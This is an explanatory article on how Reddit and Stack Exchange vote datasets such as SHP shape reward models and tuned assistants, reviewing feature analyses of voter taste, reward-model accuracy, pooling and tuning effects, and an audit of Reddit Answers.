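1. **Find the differences.** The team converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents a text's meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from only a few features at a time. It had 32 features available but used only about four for an average pair, which encouraged each feature to capture one recurring difference. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it, negative if answer B does, and zero if it doesn't apply.
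2. **Name them.** GPT-5 compared five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and suggested a short description, such as "gives a definitive answer". The team repeated this with other examples to get five candidate names for each feature. GPT-5-mini then applied each name to 300 other pairs. The team kept the name that best matched the feature's values, and dropped the feature if even that match could have been chance. On Reddit, 25 of the 32 features survived.
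3. **Compare them with the votes.** A regression estimated how well each feature predicted the winner:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·x)

Here z is the feature's value, x is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, β and γ. Including x holds length constant. The win-rate change is the predicted chance that A wins when A has more of the feature, minus the predicted chance that A wins when B has more of it.

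A change of +10% is smaller than it may sound. The team randomly swapped the two answers, so A and B are equally likely to win overall. If one answer has more of a feature worth +10%, it wins about 55 times in 100 and loses 45, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

The method can detect a preference only when paired answers differ on it, so it can't show whether a community likes or dislikes jokes if its moderators delete them all.

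### Which answers win on Reddit?

For the Reddit analysis, Movva and colleagues kept pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. They took no more than 1,000 pairs from any subreddit. Stanford NLP's SHP-2 also has Stack Exchange pairs, stored in a separate folder, but they describe using only Reddit comments, so their results don't cover Stack Exchange.

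The table gives 15 of the 25 features. "Share of pairs" is how often the two comments differed in that way.

| What one comment has more of | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Concise, direct advice without extra elaboration | +31% | 19% |
| Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29% | 20% |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10% | 18% |
| Substantive, relevant information | +8% | 18% |
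| A definitive answer | +8% | 12% |
| Informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |
| General advice, not personal anecdotes | +7% | 23% |
| No measurements, exact data or links | +7% | 10% |
| A joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3% | 11% |
| Concrete, actionable advice | 0% | 15% |
| Cautionary and corrective advice | 0% | 11% |
| A curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice | −3% | 10% |
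| No follow-up questions to the asker | −9% | 11% |
| Detailed response of several sentences | −10% | 30% |
| Brief reply without substance | −12% | 8% |

A reward model could learn a good deal about helpfulness from these pairs. Direct advice has the largest gain, relevant information also does well, and empty replies do badly. Traits that look more like taste, such as slang and jokes, have smaller effects.

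Jokes gain only 3%, which means that the joking comment wins about 51.5 times in 100. Only 12 of the 25 features had a statistically significant association with the label, so a change this small deserves little weight by itself.

But a near-tie is still surprising for a dataset about helpfulness, because a joke that replaced guidance should lose nearly every time if voters cared only about helping the person who asked. The regression adjusts for length, however, and jokes are usually short, so a real joke may do somewhat worse than +3% if longer comments tend to win.

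The feature's name describes only jokes that replace an answer, but the name is approximate, so the feature may also detect some quips added to brief advice. Dismissive quips lost slightly more often than they won, so voters seem to distinguish a witty one-liner from a rude one.

Voters favored anecdotes or encouragement over concrete guidance by 10%, but they also favored general advice over personal anecdotes by 7%, so it's unclear how much they like anecdotes. Both results could be true if they come from different communities. In the VASTU study, writing about oneself helped comments in advice forums and hurt them in science forums. Voters may also have been rewarding the encouragement rather than the anecdotes, since the first result combines the two.

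The two largest gains also look contradictory, because one is for concise advice and the other for long explanations. Such features are hard to interpret when word count is held constant, since "detailed" must then mean something other than longer. The machine-written names are rough, too. Across all seven datasets, the correlation between a feature's values and GPT-5-mini's judgments averaged only 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a name as a starting point and then reading the pairs behind it.

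Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated nine of Reddit's strongest features to check whether the names make sense to people. All nine were clear enough to apply, and eight seemed helpful for understanding what people prefer. This shows that the features are plausible, but not that they are the voters' actual reasons.

### Does confidence win, or knowledge?

Definitive answers beat less definite ones about 54% of the time. Voters could be rewarding confidence or knowledge, because a commenter who knows the answer has less reason to write "maybe".

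Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause anyone's preference, but point out that a model can learn a feature that isn't a cause. Suppose that voters upvote knowledgeable answers, and that knowledgeable people write more confidently. Even if the voters don't care about confidence itself, a reward model can lower its penalty by giving confident wording a higher score. It would then also reward confident wording from someone who knows nothing, a preference that none of the voters had.

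The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because they wanted to study subjective preferences and because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. (The paper's appendix describes removing pairs in which both answers were subjective, which must be a slip.) The results therefore don't show how much Reddit's voters reward correct answers over wrong ones, and may not apply to factual questions where one comment is confidently mistaken.

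They also don't show how voters treat a doctor who says that only an examination can tell. The +8% is an average over many communities, most of them not medical. If it applied to medical questions, voters would modestly penalize the honest statement of limits that the physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study wanted. But cautionary advice had no effect on the win rate, so voters apparently don't mind a warning about risks as long as the comment also commits to an answer.

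### Do other people share this taste?

Movva and colleagues compared Reddit with other sources of preferences using 12 traits general enough to occur in several datasets. GPT-5-mini judged which answer showed more of each trait in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. This comparison is fairer than matching up separately named features because the same judge applied the same descriptions to every dataset.

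The other four datasets in the comparison all contain answers written by language models:

- **HH-RLHF**, from the AI company Anthropic, records choices between replies in conversations with a model.
- **PRISM** contains conversations about contentious subjects, such as abortion and religion, with 21 different models.
- **Community Alignment** offered raters four replies from a single model, which its creators had prompted to express diverse values.
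- **LMArena** is a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

Replacing advice with flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Voters on Reddit and LMArena also liked an informal tone, whereas people in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked it, and PRISM's participants penalized it more than any other trait. This may be because people judge answers differently when browsing for their own interest than when completing a research task.

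But the answers differ as well as the judges. On Reddit, people chose to post their jokes and moderators chose to leave them up. HH-RLHF's jokes came from a language model whose user may have wanted a serious reply. Reddit's voters and HH-RLHF's raters might have agreed if they had judged the same jokes.

Reddit's voters also preferred critical comments that emphasized harms and negative consequences. Community Alignment's raters disliked that trait, and the separate analysis of their dataset found that they favored optimistic answers without social criticism (+12%). Movva and colleagues call the Reddit preference "anti-sycophantic".

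That goes a little too far, because a critical comment needn't criticize the asker. If a tenant asks about mold and someone replies that the landlord is breaking the law and endangering the tenant's health, the reply emphasizes harm but still takes the asker's side. The other results better support the claim that Reddit's votes don't simply teach flattery. Corrective advice had no effect on the win rate, and comments that answered without challenging the question's premise gained only 1%. A reward model would learn little from these features that favors agreeing with the asker, though it could still learn to favor agreeing with the crowd.

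Reddit's dislike of hedging also appears in other datasets. The figures below come from a separate analysis of each dataset, so the traits are similar but not identical.

| Dataset | What one answer has more of | Win-rate change |
|---|---|---:|
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14% |
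| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8% |
| Community Alignment | An answer that depends on the person's circumstances | +1% |

The penalties in HH-RLHF and LMArena may be larger partly because the features measured there also cover replies that avoid the question altogether. Replacing Reddit's votes with these other preferences would in some cases remove a reward model's preference for jokes, but in most it would keep the preference for answers that take a clear position. PRISM is a partial exception, since on controversial subjects its participants wanted an answer but not a partisan one.

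### Why does informality help answers but not posts?

Informal comments gained 7% in the Reddit pairs, but Goyal and colleagues found a slight penalty for informality in *The Language of Approval*. The two results are compatible, mainly because Goyal and colleagues examined posts and Movva and colleagues examined replies. A post has to explain a situation to strangers, and casual wording can make it harder to follow, while slang can sound friendly in a reply because the writer is joining a conversation.

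The penalty for informality in posts was also tiny, and it didn't apply to every kind. Movva and colleagues' feature covers all slang and casual wording, so it may include kinds that readers like, such as the words of agreement that slightly helped posts.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Goyal and colleagues matched posts by community and day and took the author's record into account. Movva and colleagues compared two replies in the same thread and held only length constant, so their 7% may partly reflect other traits of people who write casually, such as being funny or having practical experience. A reward model doesn't separate these traits from informality either, so the 7% is more relevant for predicting what it will learn from answers, even though it is a less careful estimate of the effect of informality alone.

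### How much of the vote can a model predict?

A reward model can learn more from these pairs than the 25 named features capture. Movva and colleagues trained one on the same Reddit data, starting from a language model with three billion parameters. On AUROC, the VASTU team's measure, the reward model scored 0.833 and the features scored 0.717, so the features captured about 65% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

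The remaining third could include things we want a reward model to learn, such as whether an answer fits the particular question. It could also include more quirks of taste that the 32 features did not capture. The scores don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Reddit's votes were the easiest to predict of the five datasets compared, partly because the team kept only Reddit pairs with a clear gap in score, which are easier than the pairs with close scores in SHP. The reward models for the other four datasets scored between 0.716 and 0.789.

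A simpler predictor did no better with the question and both comments (0.762) than with the comments alone (0.770). Movva and colleagues suggest that the comments may imply most of what matters in the question. The result also means that much of what wins votes on Reddit is visible in the comments alone. A reward model could apply the preferences it learns from those features to almost any question.

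### How accurate are SHP's own reward models?

The SHP team released two reward models of its own, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large* (780 million parameters) and *SteamSHP-XL* (three billion). Given a post and two replies, each model picks the reply it predicts people will find more helpful. Developers can also score a single reply by pairing it with a blank one, which lowers accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

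The larger model picked the preferred answer 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 72.0%. According to Stanford, a model trained only on SHP should also reach 72–73% overall, with results from 65% to 80% in individual subreddits. The table shows some of SteamSHP's results, with the number of pairs in SHP's test set for each community. (The tests left out pairs that were too long for the models.)

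| Subreddit | Pairs in test set | SteamSHP-Large | SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| legaladvice | 1,011 | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| askphysics | 587 | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| askengineers | 2,638 | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| askdocs | 455 | 69.2% | 72.1% |
| changemyview | 1,836 | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| askbaking | 1,544 | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| asksocialscience | 188 | 82.3% | 73.1% |

The figures for the small communities are unreliable. In asksocialscience, the larger model did nine points worse than the smaller one, more likely because there were few test pairs than because it was less able. The 13-point gap between legaladvice and askbaking is too large to explain that way. Good and bad legal answers may be easier to tell apart from their text than good and bad baking answers, or votes on baking answers may depend more on luck.

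These accuracies measure how well a model predicts votes, not how well it judges helpfulness. If voters reward confident wording, a model that favors it will be more accurate. Votes in legaladvice are the easiest to predict among these large communities, but nobody seems to have checked whether they match the judgment of people who know the law.

The models' documentation includes an example about someone who received 50 pounds of limes instead of five. One reply suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities, and the other is "Lime marmalade lol". The smaller model picked the marmalade reply and the larger one picked the freezing reply, so two models trained on the same votes can choose differently when one option is a casual one-liner. A single example can't show whether either model tends to favor jokes, especially since marmalade is a real use for limes.

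SteamSHP also doesn't reflect only Reddit's taste, because Stanford NLP trained both models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data as well. About 349,000 of the initial 392,000 or so training pairs came from SHP. The team then cut the SHP pairs heavily, keeping at most five per post and only those where one score was at least double the other, but didn't thin out HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF may therefore supply up to about a third of the 125,000 pairs they finally used, and on jokes those pairs would tend to counteract the ones from SHP.

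Stanford reports that a model trained on the smaller selection of r/askculinary pairs was more accurate than one trained on the full set, even on pairs with fairly close scores. This suggests that pairs with nearly equal scores add mostly noise. The full set also did worse because when a comment appears in dozens of pairs, the model can memorize it instead of learning what it has in common with other preferred comments.

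Stanford warns, without giving figures, that a model trained on one subreddit may transfer poorly to unrelated ones. This also suggests that models don't learn a general measure of helpfulness from the votes, because a model that had learned one from cooking answers should be able to apply some of it to answers about cars.

### What happens when a dataset pools communities that disagree?

Training on every community together avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dataset combines pairs from two communities, and that every pair contains a joking answer and a serious one. Community one supplies 80% of the pairs, and its voters prefer the joking answer 60% of the time. Community two supplies the other 20%, and its voters prefer the joking answer only 20% of the time. In the pooled data, the joking answer wins

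0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

or 52% of the time. If the reward model can't tell the communities apart, the gap in reward that fits this figure best is

r(joke) − r(serious) = ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08

Training on community one alone would give a gap of about 0.41, and training on community two alone would give about −1.39. The pooled value makes the model almost indifferent to jokes, although neither group of voters is indifferent and one strongly prefers serious answers.

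The pooled model still ranks the joke slightly above the serious answer in both communities. That matches the voters' choice 60% of the time in community one and 20% in community two, or 52% overall. Separate models would choose the joke in community one and the serious answer in community two, and would match the voters' choice 64% of the time overall.

A reward model, like the pooled models in the VASTU study, can avoid some of this loss if the wording reveals which community a question comes from. But an assistant's users don't label their questions with a subreddit. When someone asks about a subject that both communities discuss, the model has to apply one community's taste or a mixture of the two.

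The outcome also depends on how many pairs each community supplies, which has nothing to do with whose taste is better. With these preferences, the joking answer wins most of the pooled pairs only if community one supplies more than 75% of them. If each community supplied half, the joking answer would win 40% of the time and the gap would be −0.41. The model would then learn to prefer serious answers, even though the voters and their opinions were the same.

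For this reason, Movva and colleagues' +3% for jokes may not hold for a model trained on all of SHP. They capped each subreddit at 1,000 pairs, which weights communities much more equally than the full dataset does. Without the cap, the average gain for jokes could grow, disappear or become a loss, depending on what voters in the busiest communities like.

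## Does the voters' taste reach the finished assistant?

A reward model's preferences affect users only if developers use the model to tune an assistant. Tuning can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a frequent trait in the assistant, though other training data may cancel the preference first.

### How can tuning enlarge a small preference?

Preference tuning makes answers with high rewards more likely, but it also penalizes the assistant for moving away from the model it started as. Without this penalty, the quality of its writing can collapse. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, describe the aim of training as maximizing

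average reward − b × (distance from the starting model)

Here b is the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / b)

Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of a higher-reward answer against a lower-reward one by exp(gap / b), where the gap is the difference in their rewards.

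In the invented example of two pooled communities, joking answers won 52% of the time, which gave a gap of 0.08. If 10% of the starting model's answers contain a joke and b is 0.05, both also invented numbers, tuning multiplies the odds of a joke by exp(0.08 / 0.05), or about 5. The share of joking answers then rises from 10% to about 36%, though the size of this increase depends heavily on b.

| Strength of the penalty (b) | Odds of a joke multiplied by | Share of answers with a joke |
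|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.08 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 0.01 | about 3,000 | 99.7% |

The jump is large because, with b at 0.05, tuning raises the voters' combined odds of 52 to 48 to the 20th power.

Ivison and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 when training an assistant directly on preference pairs, and 0.01 worked best. According to the formula, that value would put a joke in nearly every answer. But the formula describes the end point of training, and developers usually stop before reaching it. Ivison and colleagues went through their pairs only three times, in small steps.

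Tuning also strengthens the preferences that compete with jokes, and larger preferences grow faster. In the Reddit pairs that Movva and colleagues studied, concise, direct advice had a win-rate change of +31%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.64. With b at 0.05, this gap would multiply the odds of direct advice by about 370,000. An assistant tuned this way should rarely replace advice with a joke, but it could easily add jokes to its advice.

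Developers can also use a reward model without changing the assistant. They have the assistant write several answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest reward. Ivison and colleagues did this with 16 answers at a time. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing a joke, at least one of the 16 will contain a joke 81% of the time. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a reward model that scores jokes even slightly higher will pick an answer with a joke whenever there is one.

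### Which developers have trained on votes?

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic tested an extra stage of training for reward models, which they called "preference model pre-training", hoping to reduce the number of human judgments they needed (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage used data from public forums such as Stack Exchange, and that its benefits carried over to several sets of human preferences. Training on human judgments came afterwards, so it could still correct whatever taste the model had picked up from the forums.

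Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, relied more heavily on Stack Exchange for its 2023 model StackLlama. According to the *StackLlama* guide, the team used Stack Exchange data to avoid the cost of gathering human feedback. The company released the model and its training code as an example for other developers.

Stack Exchange's text, as well as its votes, could have influenced StackLlama's style. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends training the language model on some of the site's text before training a reward model. A model trained this way should write somewhat like Stack Exchange's users even if its reward model learned nothing from their votes.

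More recently, WorldPM, a project by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, took up the Anthropic team's idea on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues first compared Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange by training a reward model on 800,000 pairs from each. They then tested how often each model predicted which of two chatbot answers LMArena's visitors chose. The Reddit model was right 55.1% of the time, not much better than guessing, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 62.8% for Stack Exchange.

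The test was also hard for an established open reward model, which scored only 60.2%. But Stack Exchange data did better than Reddit data on all five test sets, so the team used only Stack Exchange for the main project, collecting about 15 million pairs. Reddit's taste in jokes and anecdotes therefore has no influence through this recipe.

Stack Exchange voters' taste does have some influence on the finished assistant. The voters tended to prefer longer answers and, less strongly, answers with more Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. The reward models' predictions followed both traits more closely than the votes did. A reward model can therefore exaggerate the voters' taste, and tuning then exaggerates it further.

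Wang and colleagues' breakdown by length suggests why. When the longer answer had won, the model picked the winner 82% of the time very early in training. When the shorter one had won, its accuracy started at only 57% and improved slowly as it saw more pairs. Preferring the longer answer was an easy rule that worked for most pairs, and the model needed many more examples to learn the exceptions.

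The exaggeration shrank with more data and larger models, which affected the answers the reward models picked. The team had a Qwen assistant write 256 answers to each question and used the reward models to pick the best. The reward models picked shorter answers on average as their training went on, and the largest model picked shorter ones than a smaller model did. Developers who train a small reward model on few votes may therefore get a more distorted version of the voters' taste than those who use millions.

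The team also tested whether training a reward model on votes affects the assistant it is used to tune. They trained two large reward models on Qwen's own preference data, but first trained one of them on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They used each to tune QwQ-32B, one of Qwen's models. The version tuned with the vote-trained reward model scored higher on the team's internal tests of coding (64.5 against 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 against 73.5), and slightly higher on open-ended questions (71.4 against 70.3).

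Since the two reward models differed only in whether they had trained on votes, this is good evidence that something learned from the votes reached the assistant. However, the team published scores, not a comparison of the two versions' writing, so a higher score for creative writing could come from better stories or from a style that the test favors. It is also unclear whether Alibaba released an assistant tuned this way, and one recipe can't show how many developers still use votes.

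### How good are votes compared with other preference data?

Ivison and colleagues ran the most useful controlled comparison. They trained a separate copy of Tülu 2, an assistant with 13 billion parameters, on each of 14 preference datasets, then gave every copy the same 11 tests. The table shows some of the results; higher scores are better.

| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Coding | Following instructions | Average of six categories |
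|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | | 56.6 | 45.1 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

SHP-2 left the average almost unchanged, and Stack Exchange raised it by one point. UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote the answers and GPT-4 rated them, raised it by more than four points with about an eighth as many pairs. The copy trained on a 2024 set of LMArena preferences did worse than the copies trained on Reddit and Stack Exchange votes. Its average fell to 51.5, mainly because it did much worse on safety.

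Both vote datasets made the assistant more truthful but worse at coding. The coding loss is surprising for Stack Exchange, since many of its questions are about programming. It may come partly from the training method. With a smaller sample of 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs, training directly on the pairs lowered the coding score to 42.4, while tuning through a reward model raised it to 46.4. Neither method improved truthfulness with this sample.

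None of the 11 tests counts jokes, anecdotes or slang, so the results show how useful the votes were but not whether the assistant adopted the voters' style. The SHP-2 result also does not isolate the effect of Reddit votes, because that dataset includes Stack Exchange. A more informative experiment would give the copies the same everyday questions and compare their answers with the starting model's.

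The comparison does give developers a practical reason to leave votes out. Ivison and colleagues also trained reward models on a mixture of six datasets, with Stack Exchange supplying 23% of the pairs. Assistants tuned with these models scored slightly lower on average than those tuned with reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone. The researchers suspected that noise in the Stack Exchange pairs had hurt the larger reward model's judgment of code. Their recommended recipe uses UltraFeedback and no votes.

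### Do assistants sound like Reddit?

Today's assistants rarely tell stories about themselves or swear, according to an audit of Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature. We might expect them to do both now and then if Reddit's votes had a strong influence on them. In the audit, *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) took 1,000 questions based on real Reddit posts and compared the comments that Reddit Answers quoted with answers from three AI systems. The two OpenAI models had to search the web before answering.

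| Measure | Quoted Reddit comments | Reddit Answers | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "I", "me" and "my", share of words | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Formality score | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Hedging score | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Certainty score | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

All three systems used far fewer first-person words than the comments did, and at least 90% less swearing. The other differences were less consistent. GPT-5 was less formal than the quoted comments, while GPT-4o-mini was much more formal. GPT-5 hedged about as much as the commenters but used fewer expressions of certainty.

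Reddit Answers tends to choose formal comments, so the quoted ones are not typical of Reddit. The gap in formality between GPT-5 and an average comment is probably smaller than the table suggests, and GPT-5 may even be the more formal of the two. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, and they may write differently.

The lack of first-person stories in assistants' answers is weak evidence about votes. An assistant has never baked a loaf or sued a landlord, so a first-person story about either would be false. Developers therefore have good reason to train assistants not to tell such stories, however much readers enjoy them from people. Some of Reddit Answers' refusals include a statement that it has no personal experiences.

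The comparison also can't separate the influence of votes from that of other data when both favor the same traits. Reddit's voters most strongly preferred concise, direct advice, and most other raters like direct answers too. If an assistant answers directly, we can't tell from its writing whether it learned this from Reddit, from paid annotators or from another model. Traits on which other raters disagree with Reddit's voters, such as jokes, would point to Reddit specifically, but other data is most likely to remove those traits.

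### What could hide the voters' influence, or imitate it?

When a developer mixes votes with other preferences, a small change in the overall balance can have a large effect after tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that votes supply a quarter of the pairs, and that jokes win 52% of those pairs but only 45% of the rest. Jokes then win 46.75% of all pairs, and the reward gap becomes −0.13. With b at 0.05, tuning would cut the share of joking answers from 10% to under 1%, whereas votes alone would raise it to 36%.

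The assistant in this example would not show the voters' liking for jokes, even though a quarter of its preference data came from them. Movva and colleagues warn that preferences in a mixture may cancel out in this way or affect the model unexpectedly, because standard methods don't represent disagreement between datasets. If Reddit's voters agreed with the other raters about a trait, tuning would strengthen it.

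Later training can also overwrite what a model learned from votes. Wang and colleagues trained their largest vote-trained model further on other preference datasets and compared it with one trained only on those datasets. OffsetBias tests whether a reward model can reject well-written but flawed answers. After further training on about 7,000 comparisons, the vote-trained model was right 89.8% of the time on this test, against 83.1% for the other model. When the further training used a dataset of about 800,000 samples, the vote-trained model scored 87.5% and the other 87.9%. OffsetBias measures a skill rather than a taste, but a taste learned from votes could fade in the same way.

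Some parts of training now bypass learned preferences. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can check math and code with fixed rules, and factual claims against retrieved documents. Developers still need reward models for subjective questions, where nobody can write an accurate rule. If votes influence an assistant trained this way, they are likely to affect its advice on a family quarrel more than its solution to an equation. This is unfortunate, because the audience's taste is hardest to separate from helpfulness on subjective questions.

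An assistant could also sound like Reddit for reasons unrelated to its votes. A language model first learns to write by predicting large amounts of text. If that text includes Reddit threads, the model can pick up slang and anecdotes from comments that nobody upvoted. Developers may also ask for a friendly tone, or train on the preferences of LMArena's visitors, who also like jokes and informality.

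To isolate the effect of votes, researchers could train two copies of an assistant on the same pairs of comments, one with the real labels and the other with the labels randomly shuffled. Both copies would see the same slang and stories, so a consistent difference in their style would have to come from the votes. Neither Ivison and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran such a test.

### Can votes shape an answer without any training?

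Voters' taste can reach an assistant more directly through Reddit Answers. When someone asks a question, it searches Reddit for relevant threads, picks comments from them, and writes a single answer that quotes some of those comments. A vote can influence this answer even if no model has ever trained on votes.

Goyal and colleagues took 10,000 questions from 20 communities that offer advice or support, including r/AskDocs and r/legaladvice, which are also in SHP. They submitted every question three times and collected the full discussion threads behind the answers, 14.68 million comments in all. For questions from the larger communities, two runs gave nearly identical answers 89.6% of the time when they found the same threads, and almost never when the threads differed. The outcome therefore depends mostly on which threads the system finds, not on how it phrases the answer.

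The system was much more likely to select comments that were already prominent. The median comment it selected scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for those it passed over. Of the selected comments, 92% replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. The selected comments appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, and the rest a median of 5.9 hours after. Any advantage in votes that comments gained by being early could therefore carry over into the AI's answer.

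Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the threads but only 0.53% of the selection. Like SHP's minimum score, the selection leaves out many opinions that voters rejected, whether or not those opinions were right.

The researchers then compared the language of the selected comments with that of other comments in the same thread. The odds ratios below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait. The last column adjusts for a comment's score, its age and whether it replied directly to the post, so it comes closer to showing the system's own preference.

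| Trait of the comment | Association with votes | Odds ratio for selection | After allowing for visibility |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Formality | positive | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| Language of personal experience | negative | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Positive emotion | negative | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Toxicity | slightly positive | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Voters and the system had mostly the same preferences. Both favored formal comments over casual ones and disfavored language that suggests personal experience, such as first-person pronouns, the past tense and words for feelings. The comments' visibility accounted for about half of the system's preference for formality (51%) and over a third of its bias against personal experience (37%). The rest apparently comes from the system or from something the researchers didn't measure. The system also slightly favored directive comments, which tell people what they should or must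 do.

Voters slightly favored toxic comments, which made them more visible, but the system was less likely to pick a toxic comment than an equally visible polite one. These effects roughly canceled out, so the overall odds ratio for toxicity is close to 1.

Alternatively, some comments may earn both votes and selection because they answer the question better. The researchers did not measure relevance directly, but their main findings on visibility, formality and personal experience held when they compared only direct replies to the post and when they tested statistically how much an unmeasured factor could matter.

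The voters' apparent taste in this audit conflicts with two earlier results. Informal comments tended to win in the SHP-2 pairs, and writing about oneself was associated with high scores in VASTU's advice communities.

Part of the conflict may come from which comments each study included. SHP compares only direct replies to the post, while the audit's analysis of votes covered whole threads. A typical comment deep in a thread might be "Thank you, I felt exactly the same", which is personal, positive and informal but scores low because few people read that far. Such comments would make voters seem to dislike traits they might enjoy in a full answer. The audit also covered a different set of communities, several of them about money or law, where readers may want a more formal answer.

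Reddit Answers reduces the language of personal experience twice. The comments it quotes contain less of this language than the ones it passes over, and when it rewrites them into an answer, first-person words fall from 3.3% of the text to 0.06%. A reader may learn that a treatment "can cause fatigue" without learning that this was one person's experience. Voters can't have caused the second reduction, because the comments and their scores don't change during the rewriting.

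Outside Reddit's own search, votes seem to have little influence by this route. When web search was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it for only 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%. Across these runs and those in which search was required, only 18 of the two models' 4,932 citations (0.4%) pointed to Reddit.

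## Can developers choose whose taste a model learns?

Developers who train a model on votes can partly choose whose taste it learns. They can select which votes to use, tell the model which community cast them, overrule some of them, or try to give some voters more weight than others. All of these change what the model learns, but none fully removes the audience effect, the part of a score that reflects who votes and what they enjoy or agree with rather than how well an answer helps.

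### Does it help to select communities and pairs?

The simplest remedy is to leave out votes that seem unreliable. Stanford kept only pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other, and used at most five pairs per post. According to the Hugging Face card for the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset* (SHP), this filtering improved predictions of r/askculinary votes when one test comment scored less than 3.5 times as high as the other, but made little difference when the gap was wider.

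But if cooks on Reddit upvote jokes, a model trained on cleaner data will only learn that preference more reliably. The Reddit pairs that Movva and colleagues studied had already passed a similar filter, and comments with jokes, slang or anecdotes still won slightly more often than they lost. The team didn't analyze unfiltered pairs, so we can't tell whether the filter weakened or strengthened these preferences.

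Requiring a wide score gap may even select for popularity. In the earlier example, a joke with 9,000 readers scored 450 and a long answer with 1,500 readers scored 300. The filter would drop this pair because the joke's score is only 1.5 times the answer's. If 12,000 people had read the joke, it would have scored 600 and the filter would have kept the pair, even though the difference in readership would have distorted the result more.

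The ratio between two scores is also a poor indicator of whether the higher-scoring comment won by luck. If two comments are equally good and 15 voters each choose one at random, the votes will split 10 to 5, or more unevenly, about 30% of the time. With 1,400 voters, a split of 900 to 500 would almost never happen. Yet a filter that requires one score to be at least double the other keeps the first pair and discards the second. Developers who want to exclude lucky winners should also consider the number of votes.

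Limiting the number of comment pairs per post changes whose taste counts. With a limit of five, a strictly moderated thread with five usable comments can contribute as many pairs as a thread with 20, so strict moderation reduces a community's influence less than it would without the limit.

A developer could go further and use only strictly moderated communities. The five SHP communities whose moderators appear to delete jokes, memes or personal anecdotes supply about 27% of the dataset. Almost 40% of those pairs come from changemyview, so the model would learn a lot about winning arguments but nothing about subjects the five communities don't cover, such as baking. It would also see few pairs in which a joke gets the lower score, because moderators have removed the jokes. Voters in these communities can still favor confident answers or ones they agree with.

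### Can a model learn which community it serves?

Developers can also keep every community and label each pair with its source. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts the subreddit's name in front of each question during training. A developer can then request an answer for a particular community by adding its name.

Kumar and colleagues built the ComPRed dataset for this purpose, with 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. The Stanford researchers had looked for communities that valued helpful answers, but Kumar's team wanted communities that discuss similar subjects and differ in their values or rules. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, but r/history doesn't. The team adopted SHP's timing rule, required a twofold gap in score, and limited each thread to five pairs.

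The table's reward-model columns give the share of pairs in which a reward model picked the higher-scored comment. For the other two columns, GPT-4 compared answers from two assistants and predicted which would get more upvotes in the community, so 50% means no difference between the assistants.

| Subject | Reward model without community name | Reward model with name | Named assistant beats unnamed one | Wrong name beats right name |
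|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

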